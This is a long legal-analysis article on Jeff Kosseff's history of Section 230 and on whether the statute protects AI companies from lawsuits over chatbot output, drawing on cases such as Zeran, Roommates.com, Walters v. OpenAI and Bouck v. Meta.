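# Jeff Kosseff on Section 230 and Generative AI Output

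## Section 230 and Kosseff's account of why it exists

Section 230 (47 U.S.C. § 230) is a United States statute that protects websites, social networks and internet providers from most lawsuits over material that other people post on them. Congress passed it in 1996 as a small part of a telecommunications law. If one user defames another on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook. Jeff Kosseff, a lawyer and former journalist, wrote the law's best-known history, *The Twenty-Six Words That Created the Internet* (2019). *Interpreting the ambiguities of Section 230*, a Brookings Institution commentary, describes him as the statute's leading historian.

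It is an open question whether the same protection extends to generative AI output, because a host stores what users wrote and shows it to others, while a chatbot composes its own answers. The Congressional Research Service explained in *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that a chatbot writes word by word, predicting a plausible next word from the prompt and patterns in its training text, and that the result can include claims nobody had written before.

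### The words of the statute

Section 230's official heading in the U.S. Code, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, gives little idea of its reach. Its main provision is subsection (c)(1), the twenty-six words of Kosseff's title. Under it, no "provider or user of an interactive computer service" may be treated "as the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". "Publisher" is a term from defamation law, where someone who publishes a libel is liable for it just as its author is. If a service can't be treated as the publisher, a plaintiff has no ordinary way to hold it liable for somebody else's words.

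The statute defines two terms in that sentence. An interactive computer service is any information service, system or "access software provider" that lets multiple users reach a computer server. The Congressional Research Service gives Facebook, Google and Amazon as examples. Access software providers include makers of tools that filter, choose, analyze, digest, organize or translate content, a list that comes up in arguments about chatbots. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information on the internet.

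The words "in part" allow a single piece of content to have several providers, including a service that helped to develop it. Courts apply a "material contribution" test to decide whether a service helped enough to count as a provider. Protection therefore depends on the particular content. A newspaper's website is protected for readers' comments but not for the newspaper's own articles.

Subsection (c)(2) protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material.

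Subsection (e) lists the exceptions. Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law, so a federal prosecutor can charge a website as if the section did not exist. It also does not affect intellectual property law, including copyright, or communications privacy law. In 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking, which allows certain civil suits and state prosecutions. States may enforce other laws that are consistent with Section 230, but nobody may bring a claim under a state or local law that conflicts with it. Defamation and negligence are mostly matters of state law, so this clause stops the typical lawsuit.

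### How Kosseff came to the law

Kosseff was a reporter at *The Oregonian* and a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize for National Reporting before he took a law degree at Georgetown and practiced First Amendment and cybersecurity law at the firm Covington & Burling, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's page *Jeff Kosseff*. He described the media law part of his practice in January 2024 on a podcast of FIRE, a free-speech organization, in the episode *"Liar in a Crowded Theater" with Jeff Kosseff*. He said that people who disliked a story would complain to his clients about both the story and the comments readers had left on television stations' websites. He answered complaints about comments with a one-page letter that cited Section 230 and explained that the station could leave the comment up or take it down as it chose, and the complaints went away.

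Kosseff wanted to know how the United States had ended up with Section 230, since by his account no other country has protection this strong, and he found that nobody had written the law's history. He began pitching a book about it in 2015. He told FIRE that even academic presses hesitated because no one had heard of Section 230. The book came out in 2019, when he was teaching cybersecurity law at the United States Naval Academy, and the law became a presidential campaign issue at about the same time.

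Kosseff has since left the Academy. He is now the Silha Professor of Media Ethics and Law at the University of Minnesota and directs its Silha Center, though a July 2026 news item from the center still called him the incoming director. He is also a nonresident senior legal fellow at The Future of Free Speech.

### Bookstores, CompuServe and Prodigy

Kosseff's fullest short account of the law's origins is a law review article, *What Was the Purpose of Section 230?* (2023). He wrote it in reply to Danielle Citron, a law professor who wants to make part of the law's protection depend on a duty of care. He calls the title's question a tough one and begins his account well before the internet.

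In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books whether or not they had read them. The Court reasoned that booksellers under such a rule would sell only books they had inspected, so the public would lose lawful books too. Defamation law similarly held a distributor such as a newsstand liable only if it knew or had reason to know that it was selling something defamatory, whereas a newspaper was as liable as the author for the words it printed.

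Courts then had to decide which of these an online service resembled. In *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York heard a 1991 libel claim over *Rumorville*, an electronic newsletter available through the dial-up service CompuServe. An outside company ran the forum that carried the newsletter, and CompuServe had no chance to read an issue before it went online. In a passage reproduced by the Internet Library, the judge compared CompuServe to a library, a bookstore or a newsstand. CompuServe won without a trial because the plaintiffs had no evidence that it knew or should have known about the statements.

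Prodigy, a competitor, marketed itself as the family-friendly service. In October 1994 an unidentified user of "Money Talk", its financial bulletin board, accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont and its president of criminal fraud in a stock offering. The firm sued Prodigy for libel. In the full opinion, which Computer underground Digest (1995) reprinted within days, the court held against Prodigy its published content guidelines, its software that screened every post for offensive language, and its "Board Leaders", who could delete messages. Prodigy replied that its users posted 60,000 messages a day and that nobody could review them all by hand.

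In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain of the Supreme Court of New York, which is a trial court despite its name, agreed that bulletin boards should generally be treated like bookstores. But he held that Prodigy's "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control" had made it a publisher. He acknowledged the objection that services would now stop moderating altogether, but answered that customers who wanted a family-oriented service might pay enough to cover the added legal risk.

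That seems to have reassured few people in Washington. According to Kosseff, the court penalized Prodigy for moderating harmful content, while CompuServe, which had not moderated, avoided liability.

### What Congress did about it

Three weeks after the Prodigy ruling, the Senate voted for the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to transmit indecent material to minors online. In the House, the Republican Chris Cox and the Democrat Ron Wyden proposed an alternative on June 30, 1995. Their bill would let services moderate without becoming liable, so that companies and parents could do the filtering. It would also bar the Federal Communications Commission from regulating content on the internet. Congress never held a hearing on the bill. The floor debate takes up less than four pages of the Congressional Record, nobody raised a substantive objection, and the House added the bill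 to its telecommunications package by a vote of 420 to 4.

The committee that reconciled the two chambers' versions kept both measures and, in Kosseff's view, fundamentally changed the meaning of the Cox-Wyden text with a few small edits. Under the original text, no service would be treated as the publisher of information from "an" information content provider. The committee changed "an" to "another", which made it clear that a service has no immunity for its own content. It also separated the rule about publishing from the rule about removal. It deleted the ban on FCC regulation, one of the bill's main selling points, and left no record of why. It added the sentence that blocks conflicting claims under state law. These edits shifted the bill's main focus from preventing FCC regulation of the internet to keeping lawsuits out of court.

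This is why Kosseff says the purpose of Section 230 depends on which moment one looks at. He doubts that most members of Congress knew of or understood the provision when they voted on the final package. Still, he finds two purposes in every version: to give platforms the flexibility to moderate, and to promote free speech and online innovation by helping platforms flourish.

### The broad reading in *Zeran*

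The courts had to decide how much the twenty-six words protected, and the first federal appeals court to interpret them read them very broadly. On April 25, 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, somebody used an America Online bulletin board to advertise T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. The post told buyers to call "Ken" at the home number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with the advertisement. Zeran could not change the number because he ran his business from it. He called AOL repeatedly, but new posts kept appearing. By April 30 he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes, and then an Oklahoma City radio announcer read the message on the air.

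Zeran sued AOL, arguing that Section 230 abolished only the liability of publishers, so AOL was still liable as a distributor once he had told it about the hoax. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit rejected this argument in *Zeran v. America Online, Incorporated* (1997). Chief Judge Wilkinson wrote that distributors are one kind of publisher in defamation law, and that the statute bars any suit over a publisher's "traditional editorial functions", which include deciding whether to run a piece, hold it back, change it or take it down.

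Wilkinson also gave a practical reason. If a complaint were enough to create liability, a service would have to investigate every complaint from anyone about any message. Since it could be liable only for leaving a post up, it would delete whatever people complained about. A service that screened its own boards would also find more doubtful posts and so gain more of the knowledge that made it liable, which is the same problem as in Prodigy.

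The argument about incentives is good, but it left Zeran with nobody to hold responsible, because no one had identified the person behind the posts. Zeran blamed this on AOL's poor records.

Other courts soon followed *Zeran*, though Kosseff has become more guarded about whether Congress intended its broad reading of Section 230. In 2010, his *Defending Section 230* argued that Congress meant to cover all types of publishers, including distributors. In 2023, he acknowledged that the text could be read to leave services liable once they knew of unlawful content. He also pointed to later endorsements of the broad reading, by a House committee in 2002 and by Cox and Wyden in a Supreme Court brief in 2023. Those endorsements are rather weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1996, since even the earlier one came six years after the vote. The Brookings commentary goes further and argues that the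 courts, starting with *Zeran*, passed over real ambiguities in the legislative record. Even so, the large platforms grew under the broad reading.

### Whether the platforms needed it

That growth is the subject of Kosseff's best-known argument. His working title was *The Twenty-Six Words That Shaped the Internet*, and he changed "shaped" to "created" when he thought about companies like Facebook and Myspace. They "never could have gotten off the ground" without the law, he told FIRE. A college dropout in 2003 or 2004 could not have built a business on user content while facing possible legal responsibility for everything his users wrote. Kosseff does not claim that Facebook still depends on the law; he thinks that it could now survive without it. (Several computer scientists have informed him that computer scientists created the internet.)

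Nobody can know how the internet would have developed in the 2000s without Section 230. Under *Cubby*, a site that never moderated would still have had a distributor's defense, at least until someone complained. The argument that young companies needed Section 230 is therefore strongest for those that wanted to moderate or received more complaints than they could investigate, and a successful social network would soon have done both.

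Kosseff's support for the law is qualified. His publisher acknowledges in its summary of the 2019 book that Section 230 may need refinement. In 2023 he called Citron's plan the most nuanced he had seen, though he remained unconvinced that the statute needed to change. Some members of Congress want to go much further than Citron. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on one bill that would repeal the section immediately and another that would end it after two years.

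### Losing the protection and losing the case

Even when Section 230 does not protect a defendant, the plaintiff still has to prove a claim. The Congressional Research Service makes this point about services in general, and it applies equally to an AI company. In a defamation suit, the plaintiff must show, among other things, that the statement was false and that the defendant was at fault. The standard of fault is high for public officials and public figures, who, as Kosseff explained to FIRE, need clear proof that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

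In the Prodigy case, Ain described publisher status as only "the first hurdle" for Stratton Oakmont. His ruling opened the way to a trial on whether the posts were false and whether Prodigy had taken sufficient care, the MediaLawLetter (1995) reported. The parties settled instead. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, Prodigy said it was sorry if the posts had injured the plaintiffs' reputation, but its lawyers insisted that this was not an apology.

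Section 230 mainly changes how early a case can end. Zeran lost on the pleadings, with the judges assuming that everything he alleged was true. Without the statute, AOL would have had to argue about what it knew, when it knew it and how quickly it acted, which can be very expensive even for a company that wins.

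## How Kosseff reads the statute and what that means for chatbots

No direct statement by Kosseff on whether Section 230 covers AI output has turned up. He may have made one in a book, a post or a remark to a reporter, but his known comments on the law concern other things, so his position is unknown. His general account of the statute and the statute's wording still provide a partial answer to whether it covers AI output.

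### What Kosseff has said about AI

In January 2024, a little over a year after ChatGPT's release, Nico Perrino interviewed Kosseff on the FIRE podcast. Perrino mentioned in his introduction that generative AI had invented court citations, but Kosseff did not take up the subject. When Perrino later asked where the Section 230 debate was going, Kosseff talked about bills in Congress, a Supreme Court case on recommendation algorithms, and lawsuits over product design. They had met to discuss Kosseff's book *Liar in a Crowded Theater* (2023), which explains why the First Amendment protects much false speech. That protection matters to an AI company defending a false answer in court, but whether Section 230 bars the lawsuit is a separate question.

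His next book, *The Future of Free Speech* (2026), does deal with AI. He wrote it with Jacob Mchangama, who runs the think tank of the same name. In *A Review of The Future of Free Speech*, Conklin cites the book's passages on deepfakes and on a teenager's suicide that Conklin attributes to a chatbot. He also quotes its warning that combining AI with neurotechnology "brings us closer to a dystopian reality", which he thinks may be too alarmist. Conklin reports no view on who should be liable for what a chatbot writes, but his review is only seven pages long, so the book may well contain one. It would be Mchangama's view as much as Kosseff's.

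Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), writing about American AI law for the think tank where Kosseff is a fellow, conclude that whether Section 230 applies to an AI output would probably depend on the legal claim and the facts. They thank Kosseff for his comments but say that any remaining errors are their own. The acknowledgment doesn't show that he shares their conclusion, since people often comment on drafts they disagree with.

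Other sources mention Kosseff mostly for the law's history. Ryan's *Generative AI Will Break the Internet* cites his 2019 book in its opening footnote as a reference for Section 230 itself. Kosseff was not among the four witnesses at *Liability or Deniability?* (2026), the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing for the law's thirtieth anniversary.

### Is the company an interactive computer service?

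A company that runs a chatbot on its website almost certainly qualifies as an interactive computer service, because many people access its servers. A model that people download and run on their own laptops is a harder case. Its developer could claim to be an access software provider, since that term includes makers of software that analyzes or digests content. But to qualify as an interactive computer service, the provider must also give or enable access to a server, and someone using a laptop offline isn't accessing one.

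An AI company that qualifies as an interactive computer service would still be liable for its own content, just as a newspaper's website is. In 2019, Kosseff told Robertson in *Why the internet's most important law exists* that it doesn't matter whether a company is a publisher or a platform. If that is right, an AI company gains nothing by calling itself a platform and has to show that somebody else provided the information in dispute.

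Kosseff was also unimpressed by the idea that a service should lose protection because it uses algorithms. The plaintiffs in *Gonzalez v. Google*, which the Supreme Court heard in 2023, argued that Section 230 should not cover content that a service's algorithms had promoted. Kosseff told FIRE that the justices asked where to draw the line and got no satisfactory answer, because "the internet runs on algorithms" and everything on it reaches people that way. On this view, a chatbot's maker should not lose protection merely because the chatbot is an algorithm. But Kosseff was talking about algorithms that choose among things people have uploaded, whereas a chatbot's algorithm also writes the text.

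### Who created or developed the output?

The statute requires an information content provider to be a "person or entity". Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) gives the simplest argument against protection, which is that the chatbot is the content provider and so the company behind it is not protected. That conclusion may be correct, but the argument is incomplete. Software is not a person or an entity in the ordinary legal sense, so one still has to ask who is responsible for what it writes.

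Several parties might count as creators of a chatbot's answer. The user wrote the prompt, and other people wrote the training text and any web pages the chatbot looked up. The company built the model and chose the training text. It usually also trained the model further on people's ratings of its answers and gave it standing instructions. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues say that a company could lose protection if it contributed materially to a defamatory answer through choices like these.

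They also describe such choices as editorial discretion, which the First Amendment has long protected. An AI company will want to argue both that its answers are protected expression and that Section 230 covers them. These arguments are compatible when the company selects from other people's work, as a newspaper does with readers' letters. They are much harder to combine when the company says that a newly written answer is its own expression, because it must also argue that somebody else provided that answer.

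People who wrote the training text are usually weak candidates for the other "information content provider" that Section 230 requires. A journalist whose article was in the training data provided that article, but not a new sentence that the model put together from patterns in a vast number of documents. If the model reproduced her sentence, the company would have a better argument, but it would need to identify the source, which may be difficult when the chatbot answered without looking anything up. Printed books raise a further problem because the statute's definition refers to information "provided through the Internet or any other interactive computer service", which fits a web page better than a book that the company bought and scanned.

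Cistulli (2026) asks whether AI output is the user's speech, the platform's creation or "something entirely new". If it is something new that nobody authored, Section 230 wouldn't help the company, because no other provider would be responsible for the output.

### When several people contribute

Because the definition includes anyone responsible "in part", the company cannot win just by showing that the user prompted the answer. The user may be a content provider for that answer, but the company may be one too. Wyden and Cox (2023), who wrote Section 230, rely on the same phrase when they argue that the law does not protect ChatGPT.

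Read literally, though, "in part" would remove protection from services that everyone agrees have it. A social network limits the length of posts, crops photographs and adds headings, so it is partly responsible for how nearly everything on it looks. The material contribution test avoids this result because a service loses protection only if it helped make the content unlawful. In a defamation case, this depends on who supplied the false and damaging part. A chatbot wouldn't lose protection just for writing a polite opening sentence or putting the answer into bullet points. Legal scholar Jess Miers used this test to argue for protection in *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (Techdirt, 2023).

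A company can therefore have protection for one item on a page and not for the next. Villanueva (2026) gives an example from the social network X in *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’*. Users who see a war video on X often ask its chatbot, Grok, whether the video is real. Section 230 normally protects X against claims over a video that a user posted. If Grok replies by falsely accusing someone of faking the video, X can't use the same defense so easily, because the user only asked a question. A single chatbot answer can also be mixed, with, say, nine sentences from linked pages and one that the model made up.

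The remaining word is "another". Kosseff takes the House-Senate committee's change from "an" to "another" to mean that a service has no immunity for its own content. This is the closest his known work comes to the question about chatbots. Under his reading, a company that is solely responsible for a chatbot's answer has no immunity for it. However, he was not writing about AI, and his reading does not settle when the company is responsible.

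The word "another" also does not fully settle what happens when the user and the company are both responsible. The company could argue that the user is "another" provider, so the information came from another provider even if it also came from the company. The text allows that reading, but a newspaper could then claim protection for an article because a reader had supplied one paragraph, which is hard to reconcile with the committee's edit. Courts have taken the opposite approach. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues explain that a service's own material contribution is enough for it to lose its immunity.

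How this applies to a model's answers remains disputed. In May 2026 the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) still considered it an open question whether those answers are information from another provider or the developer's own speech.

### Three outputs about one person

Suppose a chatbot produces three different texts that falsely accuse Anna Reyes, a dentist, of fraud. Kosseff has not discussed a case like this. The result for each text comes from applying the statute's wording and the material contribution test, and only the points credited to him are his.

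Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Who is Anna Reyes?" The chatbot answers that she is a dentist who lost her license in 2019 for billing insurers for work she never did. The model invented this accusation, which appears in no source.

The user asked a neutral question and supplied no part of the accusation. The people who wrote the training text may have written about dentists, licenses and insurance fraud, but none of them wrote that Reyes had committed it. The company built and ran the system that put the claim together, and there is no other obvious information content provider, so Section 230 probably does not protect the company. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, likewise thinks an AI company is likely to count as the content provider when its model produces original, unlawful statements that nobody can trace to a source, though it expects such cases to be narrow.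 In Marketplace's *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn’t protect AI chatbots*, Chris Cox took the same view of an invented accusation against a law professor.

The company's best reply is probably that "responsible" means more than "caused". No employee wrote the sentence or knew that the model would produce it. But the definition does not mention knowledge or intent. Those matter later, when a court asks whether the company was at fault under defamation law. They mattered in 2025, when the radio host Mark Walters lost a libel suit against OpenAI over an invented claim of embezzlement.

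A user might instead supply the general charge by asking, "How did Anna Reyes defraud her patients?" The chatbot may still make up the year, the method and the lost license. The company would then have an argument for Section 230 protection on the general charge, but only a weak one on the details.

This time the chatbot searches the web and finds a local newspaper report that falsely says Reyes "billed insurers for work she never did". The chatbot repeats those words exactly, names the newspaper and links to the page.

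The newspaper is plainly another information content provider, and the chatbot has done roughly what a search engine does when it shows an extract. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, told Fortune (2025) that immunity often still applies when AI only pulls quotations or snippets from sources. She thinks a chatbot that writes something new for each user looks more like an author. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) similarly would apply Section 230 where the AI "simply aggregates" existing material. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2024), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, place AI products on a spectrum from search engines that retrieve text to "creative" systems that compose it, with protection more likely at the retrieval end. One chatbot can do both, so how it produced a particular sentence matters more than what kind of product it is.

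Section 230 would also make the most difference for the quotation. Under ordinary defamation law, a person who repeats a libel can be liable for it even if the quotation is accurate. Kosseff told FIRE about two of the exceptions, drawing on his years as a media lawyer. The fair report privilege covers accurate accounts of court filings and other official proceedings, even if the documents contain falsehoods. He relied on it more than on anything else, though its strength varies by state. The neutral report privilege extends to newsworthy statements by public figures, but many courts have rejected it. Neither would clearly cover a chatbot that quoted a newspaper's own mistake about a dentist. Without Section 230, the AI company might have to argue that it had not been careless in trusting the newspaper.

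Small changes can weaken the company's position. If the newspaper reported that a patient had accused Reyes of fraud, and the chatbot's summary says that she committed it, the model has added the damaging part. The same is true if the chatbot takes facts from an accurate report about a different Anna Reyes and attaches them to this one. The plaintiff in *Battle v. Microsoft* made a similar claim, that Bing's AI had falsely connected him with a convicted terrorist. According to Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, that case went to arbitration.

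**A polished version of the user's own claim.** A user who dislikes Reyes types, "anna reyes charged my insurance for 2 fillings i never got, make this sound professional". The user knows the claim is false. The chatbot replies, "Dr. Anna Reyes billed my insurer for two fillings that I never received."

The literal meaning of "creation" and the material contribution test give different answers here. The model wrote the sentence, so in an everyday sense the company's product partly created it. But the user supplied the name, the accusation and the number of fillings, and the chatbot added nothing false, so the company has a good claim to protection under the test. *Zeran* also supports the company, since the court there counted altering content among a publisher's traditional functions. Miers made a similar argument at a Cato Institute symposium in February 2026. SiliconANGLE reports that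 she said Section 230 has always protected editing that leaves the underlying meaning unchanged.

A chatbot can easily go beyond that kind of editing. If the user asks for a longer and more convincing review, it might add that other patients had the same experience, or that Reyes had done this for years. Those claims would be the model's inventions, like the lost license. A subtler problem arises if the user writes "I think she may have overcharged me" and the chatbot changes it to "she committed insurance fraud". That turns the user's suspicion into a statement of fact about a crime, so it would be difficult to say that the chatbot had only improved the style.

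So far the chatbot has shown the review only to the user, who already knows the accusation is false. Most of the harm to Reyes comes once the user posts it. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues note that a user who knowingly has an AI system write a false statement and then shares it could be liable under conventional defamation law. Section 230 would not protect this user, who supplied the falsehood, but it would still protect the review site.

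It is less clear whether a user who believes the invented story about the lost license and copies it onto Facebook would be liable. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues say that people who unknowingly publish a false AI statement about a private person may be liable if they did not take reasonable care to check it. But Section 230 protects any "user of an interactive computer service" as well as the provider. If the AI company is found to be the content provider for the accusation, it loses that protection, but the user who only copied the accusation can use the same finding to argue that it came from somebody else.

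## How courts decide who created the content

The material contribution test comes mainly from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, a 2008 case about a website that matched people with rooms to rent. Anyone who joined had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, along with their roommate preferences on the same points. The site supplied the permitted answers in drop-down menus. It also provided an open text box for additional comments. Two California fair housing groups sued, arguing that the site helped people discriminate illegally.

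The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and much of the West, treated the parts of the site separately. Section 230 did not protect the company for the menus, because the company had written both the questions and the answers and required every user to choose. The Congressional Research Service notes that the court also denied protection for search and email systems that filtered listings by the same traits. Section 230 did protect the company for the text box, where some users wrote openly discriminatory demands, because the company had only asked them in general terms what they were looking for.

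The court gave an example that fits AI summaries rather well. A user writes that a man did not steal some artwork, and the site's editor deletes the word "not". The site loses its protection because the edit turned an innocent message into a libel. It would keep its protection if it had only corrected the user's spelling.

Roommates.com still won the case in 2012, when the same court held that the housing discrimination laws did not apply to the choice of a roommate.

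A service can also contribute to content it did not write. Accusearch ran a website that sold details from people's confidential telephone records. It paid outside researchers to obtain them, and in *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009) the Tenth Circuit held that this made the company partly responsible for developing the information. In a passage the Congressional Research Service quotes, the court said Accusearch "contributed mightily to the unlawful conduct". The court limited this responsibility to services that specifically encourage what makes the content unlawful.

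That limit gives AI companies an argument, since OpenAI, for example, does not want ChatGPT to invent crimes and has worked to make it do so less often. But Accusearch lost even though it could name the researchers who supplied its records, and an AI company usually has no one else to name as the source when its chatbot invents an accusation.

### What makes a tool neutral

The *Roommates.com* court also said that a service may offer "neutral tools", meaning features that people can use lawfully or unlawfully and that do not themselves add to the illegality. If someone types "white roommate" into an ordinary search engine, the engine has not contributed to any discrimination that follows.

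Courts have applied this idea generously to software that arranges or trims what other people wrote. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Second Circuit ruled that Facebook did not develop users' posts by matching them to other users, because its algorithms relied on "objective factors applicable to any content". In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a man complained that a Google search result wrongly suggested he had been involved in a case about indecency with a child. Google's software had removed spaces and altered the font, and an appeals court held that these changes did not materially contribute to the alleged defamation. Two trial courts protected search engines from liability for autocomplete suggestions, reasoning that a suggestion showed only that other people had connected the plaintiff's name with the suggested words.

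People who want Section 230 to cover chatbots rely on these rulings. They call a language model neutral because it follows the same procedure for every prompt, whether the output is harmless or libelous. Their opponents respond that the rule also requires a tool not to contribute to what makes the content illegal, and that a model that invents a criminal conviction contributes everything that makes the statement illegal.

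The opponents have the better argument about invented claims. In the autocomplete cases, courts assumed that somebody else had already made the connection, but nobody had connected the dentist in the earlier example with insurance fraud until the chatbot did. The neutral-tool rule is more useful to a company whose chatbot quoted a web page or tidied up a user's words.

The Supreme Court had a chance to clarify some of this in *Gonzalez v. Google*. The family of a student killed by terrorists in Paris in 2015 blamed YouTube for recommending Islamic State videos. At the argument in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that artificial intelligence now generates poetry and polemics, which goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing or digesting content, and that such output is not protected. This is the most prominent judicial comment on the question, but it has no legal force. Gorsuch assumed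 this to ask about recommendations, and nobody in the case was suing over AI output.

The Court then decided a companion case on the scope of the antiterrorism law and sent *Gonzalez* back without ruling on Section 230. Kosseff told FIRE that this was not very surprising after Justice Elena Kagan said at oral argument that the justices were not the nine greatest experts on the internet.

### Suing over the design

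In January 2024, Kosseff thought the biggest developments in Section 230 law were happening elsewhere, in suits where the plaintiffs say they are challenging a product's design and not anything a user posted. He compared their claims to a suit over a ladder with a loose rung.

The leading case is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed over a photo or video, and teenagers began competing to record high speeds while driving. The parents of two young people who died in a crash sued Snap, the app's maker. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar the claim, because the parents blamed Snap for building a dangerous product, and Snap could have fixed it without monitoring what users posted.

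The suits over fentanyl are harder to separate from users' speech. Families in California alleged that their children had died after using Snapchat to buy drugs that turned out to contain fentanyl. A suit over the dealers' messages would normally fail under Section 230. The families instead blamed features such as disappearing messages and weak parental controls, and a California trial court let most of their claims proceed in January 2024. Nico Perrino, interviewing Kosseff that week, thought the argument was too clever, because a teenager could arrange the same purchase by telephone and nobody would call the telephone defective.

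Kosseff told FIRE that the ruling only removed the Section 230 obstacle, and that the families still had "a pretty heavy burden" and a tough case. But he thought that letting some of these suits go forward "could be good for Section 230". If the law had protected the speed filter, critics would have had another terrible example to cite against it.

Some plaintiffs have since met that burden. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's social media addiction. A few days earlier, a New Mexico jury had decided against Meta in a case about child predators on its platforms, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. Meta has asked the judge to throw out the California verdict, arguing that the woman was addicted to what other people posted, not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils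 Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

Plaintiffs cannot always avoid Section 230 by calling a claim "product design." In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred a suit by a man who had used the dating app at fifteen and met adults who assaulted him, because his claims would have required Grindr to monitor its users' communications. That reasoning is less of a risk to chatbot plaintiffs, because the defendant's own system produced the messages they complain about.

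### Chatbots in court

The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia in June 2023 and lost. A journalist named Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation, and ChatGPT wrote that Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found the claim suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that it was false.

The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Law professor Eric Goldman explains its reasons in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on his blog. The court held that a reader in Riehl's position, who knew that ChatGPT made things up and had seen OpenAI's warnings, would not have taken the output as fact. Walters had no evidence that OpenAI had been less careful than a reasonable publisher, let alone evidence of the greater fault that public figures must prove. He also admitted that he had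 suffered no actual damages. None of these grounds involves Section 230, and the Congressional Research Service noted in December 2023 that OpenAI had not raised it.

The court therefore didn't address who created the accusation. Its ruling is also a poor guide to other libel suits because it depended so much on the reader not believing the accusation. A patient who read the false claim about the dentist might well believe it.

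A second libel case has gone better for the plaintiff so far. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says Google's chatbot Bard falsely called him a child rapist, among other things. On July 24, 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the suit. Claims Journal (2026) reports she relied on ordinary defamation precedents and put off the new questions about AI. Its account mentions no Section 230 defense.

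*Garcia v. Character Technologies* needs more care, because some accounts describe it as a rejection of a Section 230 defense. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. She also sued the company's founders and Google. She blamed both the conversations and the app's design for his death.

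In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred Garcia's claims and that the chatbot app was a service, not a product. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims proceed. It was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. It treated the app as a product to the extent that the harm came from design defects, such as the lack of age checks, and not from the ideas the app expressed. The court did not mention Section 230 in its 49-page opinion, so it did not reject a defense based on that law.

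The defendants may have had tactical reasons for not raising Section 230, which is hard to combine with a First Amendment defense. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the order. The question may come up again soon. Best Law Firms reports that the plaintiffs in another suit, against OpenAI, wrote in their complaint that they expect the company to invoke Section 230.

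### Meta's advertising tools

The clearest rulings on Section 230 and generated text come from cases about advertisements rather than chatbots. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued Meta over Facebook advertisements in which scammers impersonated him to promote fake cryptocurrency investments. Meta argued that Section 230 protected it, but in 2024 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case because Forrest had alleged that Meta's software largely determined what the finished advertisements looked like. The judge did not decide whether that was true or whether it contributed to the fraud, since those were questions of fact to be resolved later.

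The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* clicked on Facebook and Instagram advertisements for investment groups, where scammers persuaded them to buy shares in a Chinese company that became nearly worthless. Some of the advertisements featured a fake version of Savita Subramanian, a well-known analyst at Bank of America. The plaintiffs alleged that the scammers made at least 86 variations of these advertisements with Meta's tools, including Advantage+ Creative, which uses generative AI to rewrite an advertiser's text and alter its images.

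Meta replied that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had provided everything fraudulent. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg rejected this argument on March 24, 2026, in an opinion excerpted in *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. He cited an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who asked Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool for an advertisement offering returns of 10 percent a week. The tool added new lines, including one promising steady weekly income from "our proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced such language without the scammers' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta".

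This appears to be the closest any court has come to deciding whether Section 230 covers AI output. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, offers one way to read it, which is that the statute does not cover new material that a model generates, as opposed to text it copies from its sources or the user. On that reading, writing the prompt does not make the user the only creator of the answer.

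*Bouck* is still a fairly weak precedent. Seeborg had to assume that the complaint was true, and the Reuters experiment showed what the tool could write, not what it had written for these scammers. A trial judge's ruling also doesn't bind other judges. Seeborg cited Forrest's case with approval for the idea that improving an advertisement's appearance to attract more clicks can be enough to lose protection. That is hard to reconcile with *O'Kroley*, unless the new appearance made the advertisement more deceptive.

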